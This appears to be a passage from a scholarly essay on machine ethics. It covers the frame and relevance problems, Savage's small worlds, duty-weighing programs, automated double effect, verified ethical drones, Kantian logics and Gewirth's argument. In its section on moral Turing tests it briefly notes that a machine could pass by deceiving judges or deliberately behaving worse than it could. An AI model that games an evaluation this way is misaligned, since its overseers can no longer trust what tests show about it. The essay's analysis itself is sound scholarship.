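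Philosophers have used the same name for the relevance problem. Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, illustrated it with a robot called R1, whose spare battery was in a room with a time bomb. R1 worked out that it could save the battery by pulling out the wagon it stood on, and did so. R1 knew that the bomb was on the wagon too, but had not inferred that pulling out the wagon would also bring out the bomb. Its designers built a second robot that worked out the side effects of its plans, and it was still proving things about the colour of the walls and the turning of the wheels when the bomb went off. A third robot could tell relevant conclusions from irrelevant ones, but the bomb went off while it was still picking out thousands of irrelevant conclusions to ignore.

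McCarthy and Hayes divided intelligence into two parts. The epistemological part represents the world so that the solution to a problem follows from the facts, and the heuristic part finds the solution. The original frame problem belongs to the epistemological part, since it concerns what a designer must write down. Dennett's robots had trouble with the heuristic part.

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm's argument depends on the relevance problem. A program that solved the original frame problem perfectly would infer that Anna's promise was still in force after the drive, but it might never have checked whether anyone on her street needed a lift.

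Lormand (1990), in *Framing the frame problem*, argued that Dennett's problem only superficially resembles the original frame problem, and so gives us no reason to disparage the standard attempts to solve the original. He thought the same of two other problems that philosophers had called the frame problem: John Haugeland's, about keeping track of important side effects, and Jerry Fodor's, about avoiding "kooky" concepts. He also thought slight variations on familiar AI methods would easily solve all three philosophers' problems.

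He seems to be right about the third robot. A program doesn't have to ignore facts one at a time, because a fact it never looks up takes no time. R1 could have saved itself with an index that listed the bomb under "wagon". An index for Carl would be harder to write, because nobody would think to list a remark about somebody's former husband under "debts".

### From how people think to what morality is like

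Two American philosophers, Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons, have used the relevance problem to draw conclusions about morality itself. In outline, the argument of Horgan and Timmons (2009), in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, is this:

1. Cognitive scientists often treat thinking as computation, in which the mind transforms representations according to rules that a programmer could write down.
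2. This approach has struggled with the relevance problem for a long time without solving it.
3. People do manage to pick out what is relevant, so they probably don't do it by following rules of this kind.
4. People can therefore master moral norms even if no exceptionless general principles fully systematise them.
5. So the fact that people master moral norms gives us no reason to expect such principles, and morality is probably too complex to have them.

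The relevance problem is hard because almost anything a person knows can bear on almost any question. When Carl's friend overheard Dora planning an assault, it would have helped Carl to remember that she belongs to a drama club, even though no rule about debts mentions drama clubs.

In *Editorial Note*, their introduction to the journal issue in which the paper appeared, Musschenga and Heeger (2009) describe the conclusion as "quite likely" on this argument. They add that general principles might still help to justify moral judgements and play a part in how people form them. The argument is therefore only against moral principles that are exceptionless and cover everything.

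The third step is doubtful, because the failures of the programs people had written by 2009 are weak evidence about all possible programs. If the brain is a physical system that a large enough computer could simulate, then some program does pick out what is relevant. Its rules would be about neurons, not promises or debts, so they would be useless as moral principles. Horgan and Timmons could accept this, since their conclusion concerns principles. But their argument then counts against a moral code that people could read, not against a machine that gives the right verdicts.

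The last step, from how people think to what morality is like, is also doubtful. A cricketer can judge where a ball will land without solving any equations, but its flight still follows exceptionless laws. If people could master only subjects that have exceptionless principles, their mastery of morality would prove that morality has them. Horgan and Timmons have an answer to that proof, but once we accept that people can master a subject whether or not it has such principles, their mastery of morality is no evidence either way. To conclude that morality probably lacks them, we need other evidence, such as McDowell's prediction that awkward cases will always turn up.

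The step is easier to defend if morality depends on people in a way that the flight of a ball does not. Suppose an act is right if and only if competent people who knew the facts would approve of it. Then if no exceptionless principle describes what they would approve of, none describes which acts are right.

### Firth's ideal observer

The American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed the best-known theory of this sort. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1951), he argues that moral statements are about how an ideal observer would react. Roughly, an act is right if this observer would approve of it. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine them all, has no personal interests or passions at stake, is consistent and is otherwise a normal human being.

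Requiring the observer to know everything seems excessive. To judge Carl, he would presumably need to know about Carl, Dora, her former husband and the money. The encyclopedia article *Ideal observer theory* suggests that we can sensibly restrict his knowledge, since a geological event in another solar system hardly matters to a theft on Earth.

Firth avoided saying that the observer knows all the *relevant* facts because he wanted to explain moral words without using any. "Relevant" would have meant "morally relevant", which would have made his definition circular. He also gave the observer no knowledge of moral facts, because an observer who already knew which acts were right couldn't help to define "right".

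A restricted description of a situation need not be viciously circular, even though we choose its facts by using the moral notions we are trying to apply. Carl is trying to decide whether to pay Dora, not to define "right", so he may use what he already knows about morality to decide which questions to ask, as a doctor uses her knowledge of medicine to decide which tests to order. The circle would be vicious only if he had to know the verdict before he could choose the questions. He can know that it matters whether Dora will hurt someone without knowing whether she will.

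Firth's point does show that nobody can choose the facts from a morally neutral position. Suppose a debt collector's form has boxes for the sum and the date but none for whether the debtor's children have enough to eat. Whoever designed the form has taken a view about what can excuse a debtor. If that view is wrong, a machine that reads the form will make the same mistake, and checking its reasoning against the form won't reveal the mistake. Prior treated errors about the situation and errors about the obligation as separate, but here an error about obligation has produced a poor description of the situation.

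We could define relevance without moral words by calling a fact relevant if the observer's verdict would have been different had that fact alone been different. Carl couldn't use this definition without already knowing the verdicts. It also gives wrong results when there are two defeaters. Suppose that Ben threatened Anna to get her promise and that her neighbour has collapsed. If we change either fact alone, she still has no duty to return the car on time, so the definition makes both facts irrelevant. But if we leave both out, we will conclude that she does have that duty. We therefore need a test that applies to all the omitted facts together.

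### Savage's small worlds

The American statistician Leonard Savage came closer to such a test in his theory of how a rational person chooses under uncertainty. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published in 1954), Savage uses "the world" for whatever a person is concerned about. A state of the world is a description of it "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", and an act yields a consequence in each state.

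A reasoner's world can be large or small, depending on what she is concerned with. If a cook is concerned only about the one brown egg in a box of twelve, "the brown egg is rotten" describes her world completely. If she is concerned about the whole box, the same sentence leaves out the other eleven eggs, each of which may be good or rotten, so it fits 2¹¹, or 2,048, states. We get the smaller world from the larger by ignoring some distinctions between states, not by ignoring some of the states.

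Savage thought that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle, but he objected to using one enormous world, such as the entire history of the universe, for all purposes. He argued that the idea of such a world is vague, and that trying to make it precise would probably make it less than universal. People would also have to choose a plan for their whole lives in one decision, covering every contingency. He called this "utterly ridiculous", since people can't even plan a picnic or play chess that way and have to isolate small problems instead. Savage could not formulate criteria for choosing these small worlds, and thought the choice might always be a matter of judgement and experience.

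Savage could say more about what makes a small world satisfactory. In one of his examples, Jones is deciding whether to buy a convertible. Owning it looks like a definite consequence, but how good it would be depends on whether Jones gets his holiday in the sun and whether anyone in his family falls ill. So a consequence in the small world is an act with uncertain results in the larger one.

In Savage's mathematics, acts have the same ranking in the small world as in the larger one, because he defines the small world's ranking by the acts' expected values in the larger world. But anyone who uses a small world to save effort hasn't worked out those values. They are more likely to estimate the probability of each small-world state, give each consequence its average value, and multiply, which can produce the wrong ranking.

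Suppose there has been another mining accident. A single crew is in shaft A or shaft B, with a 60% chance of A. The rescuers can block only one shaft, and this time everyone in an unblocked shaft will drown. Their small world has two states, "in A" and "in B", and two consequences, "the crew lives" and "the crew drowns". They have left out the size of the crew, which may be five or fifteen.

In the first mine, a crew of either size is equally likely to be in either shaft. In the second mine, a maintenance crew of five works only in shaft A and a main crew of fifteen works only in shaft B.

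| | First mine | Second mine |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the crew if it is in A | 10 | 5 |
| Average size of the crew if it is in B | 10 | 15 |
| Average size overall | 10 | 9 |
| Block A: shortcut | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 |
| Block B: shortcut | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 |
| Block A: lives actually saved on average | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 5 = 3 |
| Block B: lives actually saved on average | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.4 × 15 = 6 |

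In the first mine the rescuers don't know how many lives are at stake, but they can safely leave this out. In the second, leaving it out reverses the ranking and leads them to block the wrong shaft.

Savage's condition for a satisfactory small world distinguishes the two cases. Let f and g be any two consequences in the small world, and let S be any event in it that has some chance of happening. The condition is that

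E(f − g | S) = E(f − g),

where E stands for the expected value in the larger world. In other words, learning which small-world state obtains should make no difference to how much better we expect one consequence to be than another. In the first mine, the crew's living is better than its drowning by ten lives on average, whichever shaft it is in. In the second mine the difference is five lives in A and fifteen in B.

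When the condition fails, a person's choices also give a misleading impression of what he believes. Rescuers in the second mine who knew about the crews would block B. An onlooker who thought only in terms of "lives" and "drowns" could explain this by supposing that they gave B a probability of two in three (6/9), although they give it only 40%. Savage calls a small world a *microcosm* if the probabilities it suggests are the true ones. He calls it a *pseudo-microcosm* if it satisfies his postulates of rational choice but may suggest the wrong probabilities. (Strictly, both terms apply only to small worlds with infinitely many states.)

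Savage felt that the risk of mistaking a pseudo-microcosm for a real microcosm was "remote". His clearest example of a safe omission is a lottery, where the value of a car to the winner doesn't normally depend on which numbers were drawn. The risk seems greater in moral cases, because whatever makes a situation likely often affects what is at stake in it. For instance, the debtors most likely to pay late are often those whom paying would hurt most.

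Savage also admitted that his condition is unsatisfactory as a test, because we apparently can't check it without taking the larger world "much too seriously". To find out whether they may ignore the size of the crew, the rescuers would have to work out how large it is likely to be in each shaft, which is what they hoped to avoid.

But they don't need to satisfy the condition exactly to make this one decision. If a and b are the average sizes of the crew in A and in B, blocking A is better whenever 0.6a > 0.4b, that is, when b is less than 1.5 times a. If the rescuers know that every crew in this mine has between eight and eleven people, they can block A without asking more, since eleven is less than 1.5 times eight. They know an upper limit on how much the omitted facts could matter, and it is too low to change the decision. People often know such limits. Anna doesn't know how inconvenient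 it will be for Ben to get his car back late, but she knows it will be much less serious than her neighbour's death.

Such a limit doesn't help if the crew is in a third shaft that isn't on the map, because the rescuers have then left out a state and not just a distinction. *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, a thesis on Savage's theory, calls this "state space uncertainty" and argues that his theory of small worlds can't accommodate it. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, a person is in a small world only if it is always feasible to look before leaping. In an example from *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds*, a manufacturer can safely claim that no other design for a can uses less tin, but an engineer designing a flight control system can't foresee all the conditions it will meet. The economist Ken Binmore complains that many people have forgotten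 the difference between small and large worlds. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), he writes that Savage's modern followers treat his theory as the rational way to choose in all circumstances.

Other people can also make an omission unsafe. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, points out that researchers in machine ethics have mostly given machines well-formed moral problems to solve. He argues that even in a simple domain people may deceive a machine into acting unethically, and that the machine would need sophisticated cognitive abilities to avoid this. Suppose a lending program never asks what the money is for, because hardly any borrowers have ever wanted it for a crime. The omission is safe at first, but once it becomes known, people who want money for a crime will prefer to borrow from that program.

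### People leave things out too

People face these difficulties too. Björnsson and Finlay (2010) observe in *Metaethical Contextualism Defended* that we typically have to decide what we ought to do without complete information. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm admit that any formal system of ethics may need revision when applied to real situations, but they add that humans are "faced with the very same fact", so this may not disqualify a machine from passing a moral Turing test.

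This is a good reply to anyone who thinks acting responsibly requires a complete description. Anna acts responsibly when she drives her neighbour to hospital, even though she has never had a complete description of any situation. If a machine does need one, some difference between Anna and the machine must explain why.

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm suggest holding moral machines to a higher standard than people, because a machine that merely matched us would be as fallible as we are. A machine might fail this stricter test by leaving out facts that a person could also have missed. They also claim that human ethics will always go beyond any formal system, because every such system will have unacceptable consequences in some situation. If so, people have some way of noticing what the system has left out. People and machines both start with incomplete information, but that doesn't show that a machine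 could notice these omissions too.

A review of McKeever and Ridge in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a procedure that people may already follow. They check the situation again for anything they left out, and if a feature they hadn't noticed now seems important, they start over. A programmer could easily write this loop, but the part that makes a feature seem important is much harder to write. When Anna saw her neighbour on the pavement, she was thinking about Ben's car, yet she knew that her neighbour mattered more without searching a list of possible emergencies.

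People are not always good at this either, and we judge them by what a reasonably careful person would have noticed in their place. Nobody would blame Anna for not knowing the weather in Lisbon, but if she had walked past her neighbour while reading her phone, we would think she should have looked up. We could judge the designer of a machine the same way, by asking which facts a careful person would have had it check. The answer would be partly a moral judgement, like the choice of boxes on the debt collector's form.

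## What have formal systems achieved in restricted domains?

A formal system that leaves out relevant facts does little harm if somebody controls which cases reach it. Suppose a library charges ten pence a day for late books and sends anyone with an excuse to a librarian. The program that calculates the fines needs only the due date and the return date. It can ignore illness, bereavement and burst pipes because the librarian deals with readers who mention them.

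Gerdes and Øhrstrøm recommend this kind of restriction for moral machines in general. Since nobody can describe everything, they propose describing a limited region of space and time, with a limited selection of people, objects and rules. The designer of such a system asserts Holton's "That's it" in advance for a whole class of cases. The designer's assertion is easier to believe than Carl's, because a designer can often arrange the domain to make it true, as the library does with its librarian. It can still be false, since a shy reader just out of hospital will be fined if she says nothing.

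The American philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent, which Gerdes and Øhrstrøm summarise:

- An *ethical impact agent* is a machine whose use has obvious moral effects. Moor's example is the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which spare young boys a dangerous job.
- An *implicit ethical agent* avoids bad outcomes because of its design, without reasoning about them. A cash machine that blocks purchases when it detects a pattern typical of fraud is one.
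- An *explicit ethical agent* carries out ethical reasoning within a restricted domain, because its program makes it do so.
- A *full ethical agent* has consciousness, intentions and free will, as people do, and can be responsible for its actions.

Moor thought that robots of the last kind were pure speculation and that researchers should work on limited explicit agents. The library's program is not even a limited explicit agent, because it contains a tariff but no reasons for it.

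### The comparative moral Turing test

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser (2000) proposed the comparative moral Turing test for judging moral machines. A judge reads descriptions of what a person and a machine did in morally significant situations, without knowing which is which, and decides which acted less morally. The machine passes if judges don't pick it more often than the person. Allen and his colleagues didn't ask the judge to identify the machine, because the judge might recognize it by its behaving better than people do. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm set a higher standard, requiring the test to establish which agent is "unfailingly more moral" across a set of situations.

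Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz (2016) objected to any moral Turing test, including the one Gerdes and Øhrstrøm had in mind. They argued that imitation is the wrong basis for a test, because a machine could pass by deceiving the judges, reasoning badly, or behaving less well than it could. They preferred verification, in which designers build a transparent reasoning process and check it before anyone relies on it.

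Verification also has a statistical advantage over testing. Suppose a machine behaves well in 999 situations out of 1,000 and disastrously in the other. A test with 100 randomly chosen situations has about a 90% chance of missing the disaster (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). Someone who can examine the machine's rules may find the fault before it causes a disaster.

### Adding up Ross's duties

Hooker and Kim criticise Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson's work in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, but say that nobody has done more to develop machine ethics. The Andersons' first program applied hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most net pleasure. *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011) says this work established that a program can compute the correct act by the standard of a well-known theory. But utilitarianism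 can require sacrificing one person for the good of many, and the Andersons soon turned to Ross.

In a 2004 paper that Gerdes and Øhrstrøm quote, the Andersons and a colleague suggested a program that multiplies intensity, duration and probability to get a value for each of Ross's seven duties that is relevant to an act, then adds the values. They gave no numbers for a case like Anna's, but we can invent some. Breaking her promise to Ben might have an intensity of 3, a duration of 1 and a probability of 1. The help her neighbour needs might have an intensity of 8, a duration of 10 and a probability of 0.5 that the drive makes the difference.

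| Duty | Drive to the hospital | Return the car at noon |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping promises | −3 × 1 × 1 = −3 | 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 |
| Helping others | 8 × 10 × 0.5 = 40 | −8 × 10 × 0.5 = −40 |
| Total | 37 | −37 |

Anna ought to drive to the hospital. If her neighbour has only sprained an ankle, the help might be worth 1 × 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The totals are then −1.2 and 1.2, so she ought to return the car.

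Both verdicts are sensible only because the numbers are convenient. It isn't clear how long a broken promise lasts, or why an intensity of 3 for a promise should be on the same scale as 8 for a collapse. The formula also relies on an undefended adding-up principle of the kind Ross lacked.

The Andersons' answer was to have a program learn the principle from cases. *Philosophy Now*'s article *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* traces the idea to John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which one generalises from intuitions about particular cases, tests the generalisation on further cases, and repeats until principle and intuition agree. In *MedEthEx*, Anderson and colleagues describe a prototype adviser for health care workers that learns this way about one type of dilemma. It used inductive logic programming, in which a program searches for a logical rule that fits the examples. *Logic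 Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) notes that this method doesn't need the huge numbers of examples that some other kinds of machine learning do.

Hooker and Kim explain the approach with a patient who refuses to take a medicine at the prescribed time. The medicine would make him a little more comfortable, and skipping it will do no harm. Should a reminder system notify the overseer? The Andersons score each option for three duties:

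| Option | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | 2 |

They took the right answer, not to notify, from a book by two biomedical ethicists. From judgements of this kind, the program learned that a health care worker should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to avoid harm to any degree or severely violate the duty to do good. In the reminder case, accepting the decision would do neither, so the system does not challenge it.

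Simple addition would also favour leaving him alone, by 1 to −1, but it doesn't always agree with the learned rule. Suppose a patient makes a fully autonomous decision to refuse a treatment she badly needs. Accepting her decision might score −2 for harm, −2 for good and 2 for autonomy, a total of −2. Challenging it would reverse each score, for a total of 2, so addition favours a challenge. The learned rule doesn't, because her decision is fully autonomous.

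Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, claimed that a machine can learn an ethical principle from examples of correct judgements and act on it "at least in a limited domain". This seems right, but ethicists made many of the moral judgements beforehand by choosing the duties, scoring each option and giving the right answers to the training cases. The Andersons' later program GenEth, a "general ethical dilemma analyzer", also relies on a dialogue with ethicists. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test" for such machines, which a machine passes if enough of its answers match those of an ethicist, so a machine that shared the ethicist's mistakes could still pass.

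The Andersons restricted their domain further by excluding questions on which ethicists disagree, and argued that machines shouldn't be allowed to decide these. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may be unable to avoid deciding, since doing nothing is also a choice. The reminder system, for example, has to either notify the overseer or not.

Hooker and Kim also think the scores misrepresent autonomy. A company might be able to raise its share price by giving false evidence that sends an innocent manager to prison. If each of 10,000 shareholders gains 1 and the violation of her autonomy counts as −2, the total is 9,998 in favour of framing her. To prevent this, the violation would have to count as −10,001, but with a single shareholder −2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim can't see why her autonomy should matter more when more people would profit from violating it. This problem doesn't arise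 in the reminder system because it deals with one patient at a time.

### Side effects and means

The doctrine of double effect concerns acts that have both good and bad effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote a program that permits such an act if:

- no rule forbids it;
- the good effects outweigh the bad ones by more than a set margin;
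- the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad one; and
- the bad effects are not a means to the good ones.

They tested it on two well-known cases. A runaway trolley is heading for two people who can't move in time. In the first case, the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can stop it only by pushing a man in front of it. Studies have found that most people's judgements fit the doctrine, which permits switching the trolley but not pushing the man.

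The program combines a theory of how events change the world with a logic that has operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote 39 formulae for the first case and 38 for the second. They gave each death a value of −1, set the margin at 0.5 and included the agent's obligation to save the two people as a premise. They would have preferred the program to derive that obligation from more basic premises.

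To tell a means from a side effect, the program removes every formula that mentions the people or objects involved in the bad effect and checks whether the good effect still follows. If we remove the man on the side track, the agent can still switch the trolley and save the pair, so his death is a side effect. If we remove the man whom the agent pushes, nothing stops the trolley, so his death is a means. The program reached the expected verdicts, and no single step took much more than a second.

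Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that this definition of a means is "far from perfect". One problem is that it tests whether the person is necessary rather than whether his death is. Suppose the switch works only because the man on the side track is running a generator. If we remove him, there is no power and the pair die, so the program would count his death as a means and forbid switching, even though the agent needs his generator and not his death.

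The designers also left out the clause that the agent would rather not have to perform the act, because it requires reasoning about what would be true in other circumstances. The program treats an act as permitted whenever it can't derive that the act is forbidden. If the designers forget a prohibition, the program will therefore treat the forbidden act as permitted, just as the closed-world assumption turns gaps in Carl's records into denials.

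The doctrine also requires information about intentions. Two driverless cars might both hit a dog to avoid hitting a person, although one of them has learned to like killing dogs. Only the other car complies with the doctrine, and nobody could tell which one it is from their behaviour on that occasion. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore say that nobody can verify a system whose internal states are completely hidden.

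*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) reports that researchers have used the same logic to model weakness of will and virtue ethics. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) point out that a robot that reasons in this way must first turn what it perceives into formulae. They expect conflicting reports when several machines report to one that has to decide. In the trolley cases, by contrast, the designers had already written down which facts were true.

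### Choosing where to land

ETHAN, a system for unmanned aircraft developed by Louise Dennis and her colleagues, took the approach that Arnold and Scheutz recommend. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), ETHAN's designers assumed that the aircraft's ordinary operation was ethical by default and used ethical reasoning only in exceptional circumstances. In those circumstances, a planning system proposes several plans and labels each with the principles it would violate, such as a rule of the air or a rule against certain kinds of collision.

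*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) defines an ethical principle Eφ to mean that the agent considers it unethical to cause ¬φ or let it happen. An ethical policy is a finite list of such principles, ranked from most to least serious, with ties allowed. The agent picks the plan whose violations are least serious.

The researchers checked the agent by *model checking*, in which a program examines every possible run of a system to see whether a formula is always true. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explains that the check can use a simplified model of the system or the actual program. The formula was roughly that if the aircraft chooses a plan that violates a principle, every other available plan is worse. The check covered every combination of available plans. It confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on a public road only if there was no empty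 field.

With three possible landing sites there are only seven combinations in which at least one is available, and with ten there are 1,023. A computer can easily check them all, whereas a test on a random sample could miss a case where the policy fails. But the check relies on the labels the planning system gives the sites. If the system labels a field as empty and a family is having a picnic there, the aircraft may land on them while fully complying with its policy. The check also doesn't show that the policy ranks the principles correctly.

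The world can also change while the aircraft is deciding. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) noted that model checkers couldn't handle such changes in real time. Researchers have since mostly tried to combine verification with other methods. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) adds a reasoning unit to a machine that learns from rewards, and components meant to guarantee that the machine meets the obligations the unit infers. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes ethical verification throughout a system's development, instead of only at the end. It also describes work by Priya and Rao, who combined operators for obligation and time to verify properties such as fairness.

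Fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true, looks promising for representing words like "harm". But *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) concludes from a short review that fully implemented and validated fuzzy systems for ethical decisions "remain unexplored".

### Testing an agent's reasons

Hooker and Kim wanted to avoid relying on ethicists' intuitions, which they think are no more reliable than anyone else's. They start from the idea that people act for reasons, so every action has the form "if these reasons apply, do this". Suppose a man sees a watch in an open display case and steals it (A) because he wants a new one (C₁) and can get away with it (C₂). His *action plan* is C₁ ∧ C₂ ⇒ A.

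Since reasons that justify an act for one person justify it for anyone in the same position, Hooker and Kim require him to be able to imagine everyone acting on them. If C stands for all his reasons, the plan of an agent a passes only if

◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x))).

Here P means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that". The thief's plan fails because, if everyone who wanted a watch and could get away with stealing one did so, the shop would lock its display cases and he could no longer get away with it.

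The result depends on how we describe the reasons. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance driver who uses his siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss. Few drivers are ever in exactly that position, so nobody would crack down if they all did the same, and his plan would pass. But if he would also use the siren to collect his children on time, his real reason is that he is in a hurry for something important. That plan fails, because the city would soon notice ambulance drivers using sirens whenever they were in a hurry. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general description that is still true of the agent's reasoning, and a person has to find that description.

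They add two more tests. A plan must not interfere with other people's ethical action plans, and it must produce at least as much expected benefit as any available alternative that passes the first two tests. They apply all three to the patient who refuses his medicine. Telling the overseer doesn't stop the patient from doing anything he plans to do, so it doesn't violate his autonomy, even though he would rather the overseer didn't know. Notifying also brings some benefit, so their tests favour it.

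The two approaches give opposite verdicts on the same facts in the same restricted domain because they disagree about what autonomy is. The Andersons count acting against the patient's wishes as a violation, while Hooker and Kim count only interference with his actions. Restricting the domain may settle which facts to consider but not how to interpret them.

Hooker and Kim claim to need human judgement "only in matters of fact". But they leave it to the programmer to decide what an agent can rationally believe and which description of the reasons is correct. They don't report a program that applies the tests.

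Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, tries to do without built-in moral rules too. In Olson's logic, a *maxim* has the form "I will do this act for that purpose", and an agent may act on a maxim only if the act would still achieve its purpose in a world where everyone acted on it. In the first of three examples, Karli wants to borrow travel money from Jan with a false promise to repay it. Olson supplies three facts by hand:

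1. Someone else also wants travel money.
2. Promising to repay gets you money only if the other person believes you.
3. People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

If everyone who wanted travel money made false promises, somebody would make one, by the first fact. Nobody would then believe any promise, by the third, and Karli's promise wouldn't get her the money, by the second. Yet she intends to get the money by promising, so she wills a contradiction, and her maxim is impermissible. Olson also derives that murdering a rival for a job and resolving never to help anyone are impermissible, using two background facts for each.

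It is impressive that none of these facts contains an "ought", but they can't all be true of our world. Somebody has already made a false promise to repay money, so by the third fact nobody believes such promises, and by the second, promising never gets anyone money. Even an honest promise to repay would then fail the test. Olson recognises that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add words like "few" and "most" to the logic. Leaving out the third fact causes the opposite problem, because no contradiction then follows and Karli's lie counts as permissible.

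Olson also admits that describing a maxim properly probably still takes moral judgement. Murdering Jan could truthfully be described as "destroying a collection of cells", and the logic might permit it under that description.

### Checking a theory

Some of the most rigorous work in machine ethics doesn't decide cases. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that every agent must accept a moral principle or contradict herself. In outline, an agent who acts for a purpose regards that purpose as good. She needs freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so she must regard them as necessary goods and therefore claim a right to them. She claims this right only because she is an agent, so she must accept that every other agent has it too.

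Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, translated Gewirth's argument into a very expressive logic and checked it with the program Isabelle/HOL. The conclusion followed only after they added premises that Gewirth hadn't stated. One is that whatever an agent regards as a necessary good ought to be so if it is possible. Another strengthens "ought implies can" to "if something ought to be so, it ought to be possible". A third connects interference with impossibility. With these premises, an ordinary laptop verifies the whole proof in under a second.

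They also checked that the premises are consistent. The program found an interpretation with one individual and two possible worlds in which all the premises are true. Even an interpretation this small proves consistency, because contradictory premises wouldn't have any.

A philosopher who doubts Gewirth's conclusion now knows she has to reject one of the listed premises. She might start with the one about interference. As Fuenmayor and Benzmüller state it, somebody successfully interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state can't come about. So if an earthquake makes it impossible for a man to have freedom and well-being, somebody must be interfering with him. The program can't detect this problem, because the premise doesn't contradict anything else on the list.

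Consistency is a weak requirement, since even the rule that nobody ought to pay debts on a Tuesday meets it. A consistency check also requires no facts about anyone's situation, so the completeness requirement doesn't apply to it. For the same reason, Carl can't work out from Gewirth's principle alone whether to pay Dora. He would need to know whether keeping the money would interfere with her freedom and well-being, and whether paying would interfere with her former husband's.

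### Does human ethics exceed every formal system?

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm think that success in restricted domains will never add up to human ethics, because every formal system goes unacceptably wrong somewhere.

Their main example is the robot in *I, Robot* that saved Detective Spooner, who had the better odds of survival, and let the girl drown. They point out that a utilitarian would approve of the robot's choice because it gave the better chance of saving a life, and that the doctrine of double effect can also support it by treating the girl's death as a side effect. On their reading, Spooner's complaint is that the robot's whole system of reasoning needs revision.

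But another formal system would give Spooner's verdict. Suppose his chance of survival was 45% and the girl's was 11%. If the robot counts a child's life as five times as important as an adult's, saving the girl scores 0.11 × 5 = 0.55 and saving Spooner scores 0.45. A rule that children always come first would give the same verdict. Somebody could no doubt find a case where these rules seem wrong too, perhaps one where the child has almost no chance of survival. The film shows that one system has a consequence Spooner rejects, which is far from showing that every possible system does.

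Gerdes and Øhrstrøm find a deeper reason in the Danish philosopher K. E. Løgstrup. He held that people's lives are so intertwined that we always hold something of another person's life in our hands. This creates an ethical demand to protect whoever has been placed in our trust and to act entirely for that person's sake. The demand is paradoxical because someone who helps only because she feels it is not acting purely for the other person. It requires her to help without needing the demand. Løgstrup also thought that ethics keeps us aware of the concerns we set aside when we choose, however good our arguments were. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm conclude that the robot's calculation, even if optimal, didn't meet the demand.

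Løgstrup's point is about the spirit in which someone acts, so it would count equally against a robot that saved the girl because a rule required it, or a man who dived in after her from a sense of duty. It doesn't show that saving Spooner was the wrong decision, since he was also drowning and depended on the robot just as much as she did. If human ethics exceeds formal systems in Løgstrup's sense, it also exceeds much conscientious human behaviour.

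To prove their claim, Gerdes and Øhrstrøm would need a method for finding an unacceptable consequence in any system. The claim seems false in a domain with finitely many possible situations, because a table could list the right verdict for each one. Such a table is a formal system, even if nobody knows which table is the right one. In an unlimited domain, the claim is close to McDowell's prediction that awkward cases will always turn up for any moral code. The film adds one more such case to the evidence for that prediction.

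This assumes that the right verdict doesn't depend on the system's output, but it can. Suppose a kidnapper reads the verdict on Carl's debt as soon as the system prints it. If the system prints "Carl ought to pay", the kidnapper will kill a hostage if Carl pays. If it prints anything else, or nothing, he will kill the hostage if Carl doesn't pay. Whatever the system does, it fails to print the right verdict. Turing's proof about the halting problem uses the same trick, which works against every system whose output the kidnapper can read.

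The argument proves that every formal system gets some situation wrong, so in a sense every system fails. But it doesn't prove that people do any better. The kidnapper could listen to Anna instead, and then whatever she said about Carl's debt would be wrong. She could keep the right answer to herself, but so could a second machine whose output the kidnapper can't see.

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm admit that people also have to revise their views. This weakens their conclusion, because they compare a formal system at one moment with human ethics over its whole history. If someone wrote down all of Spooner's present moral opinions, some would presumably have unacceptable consequences too. If human ethics is still better than Spooner's opinions, it is because people can notice a bad consequence and change their minds.

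It would be fairer to compare people who revise their views with a machine that revises its rules. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm suggest adding "trust-related components" to a formal system so that it can learn from experience. They recognize that such a machine would first have to work out whom to trust. If it learned about debts only from people like Dora, it would probably conclude that Carl should pay without asking questions.

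## Do systems that learn from examples avoid the problem?

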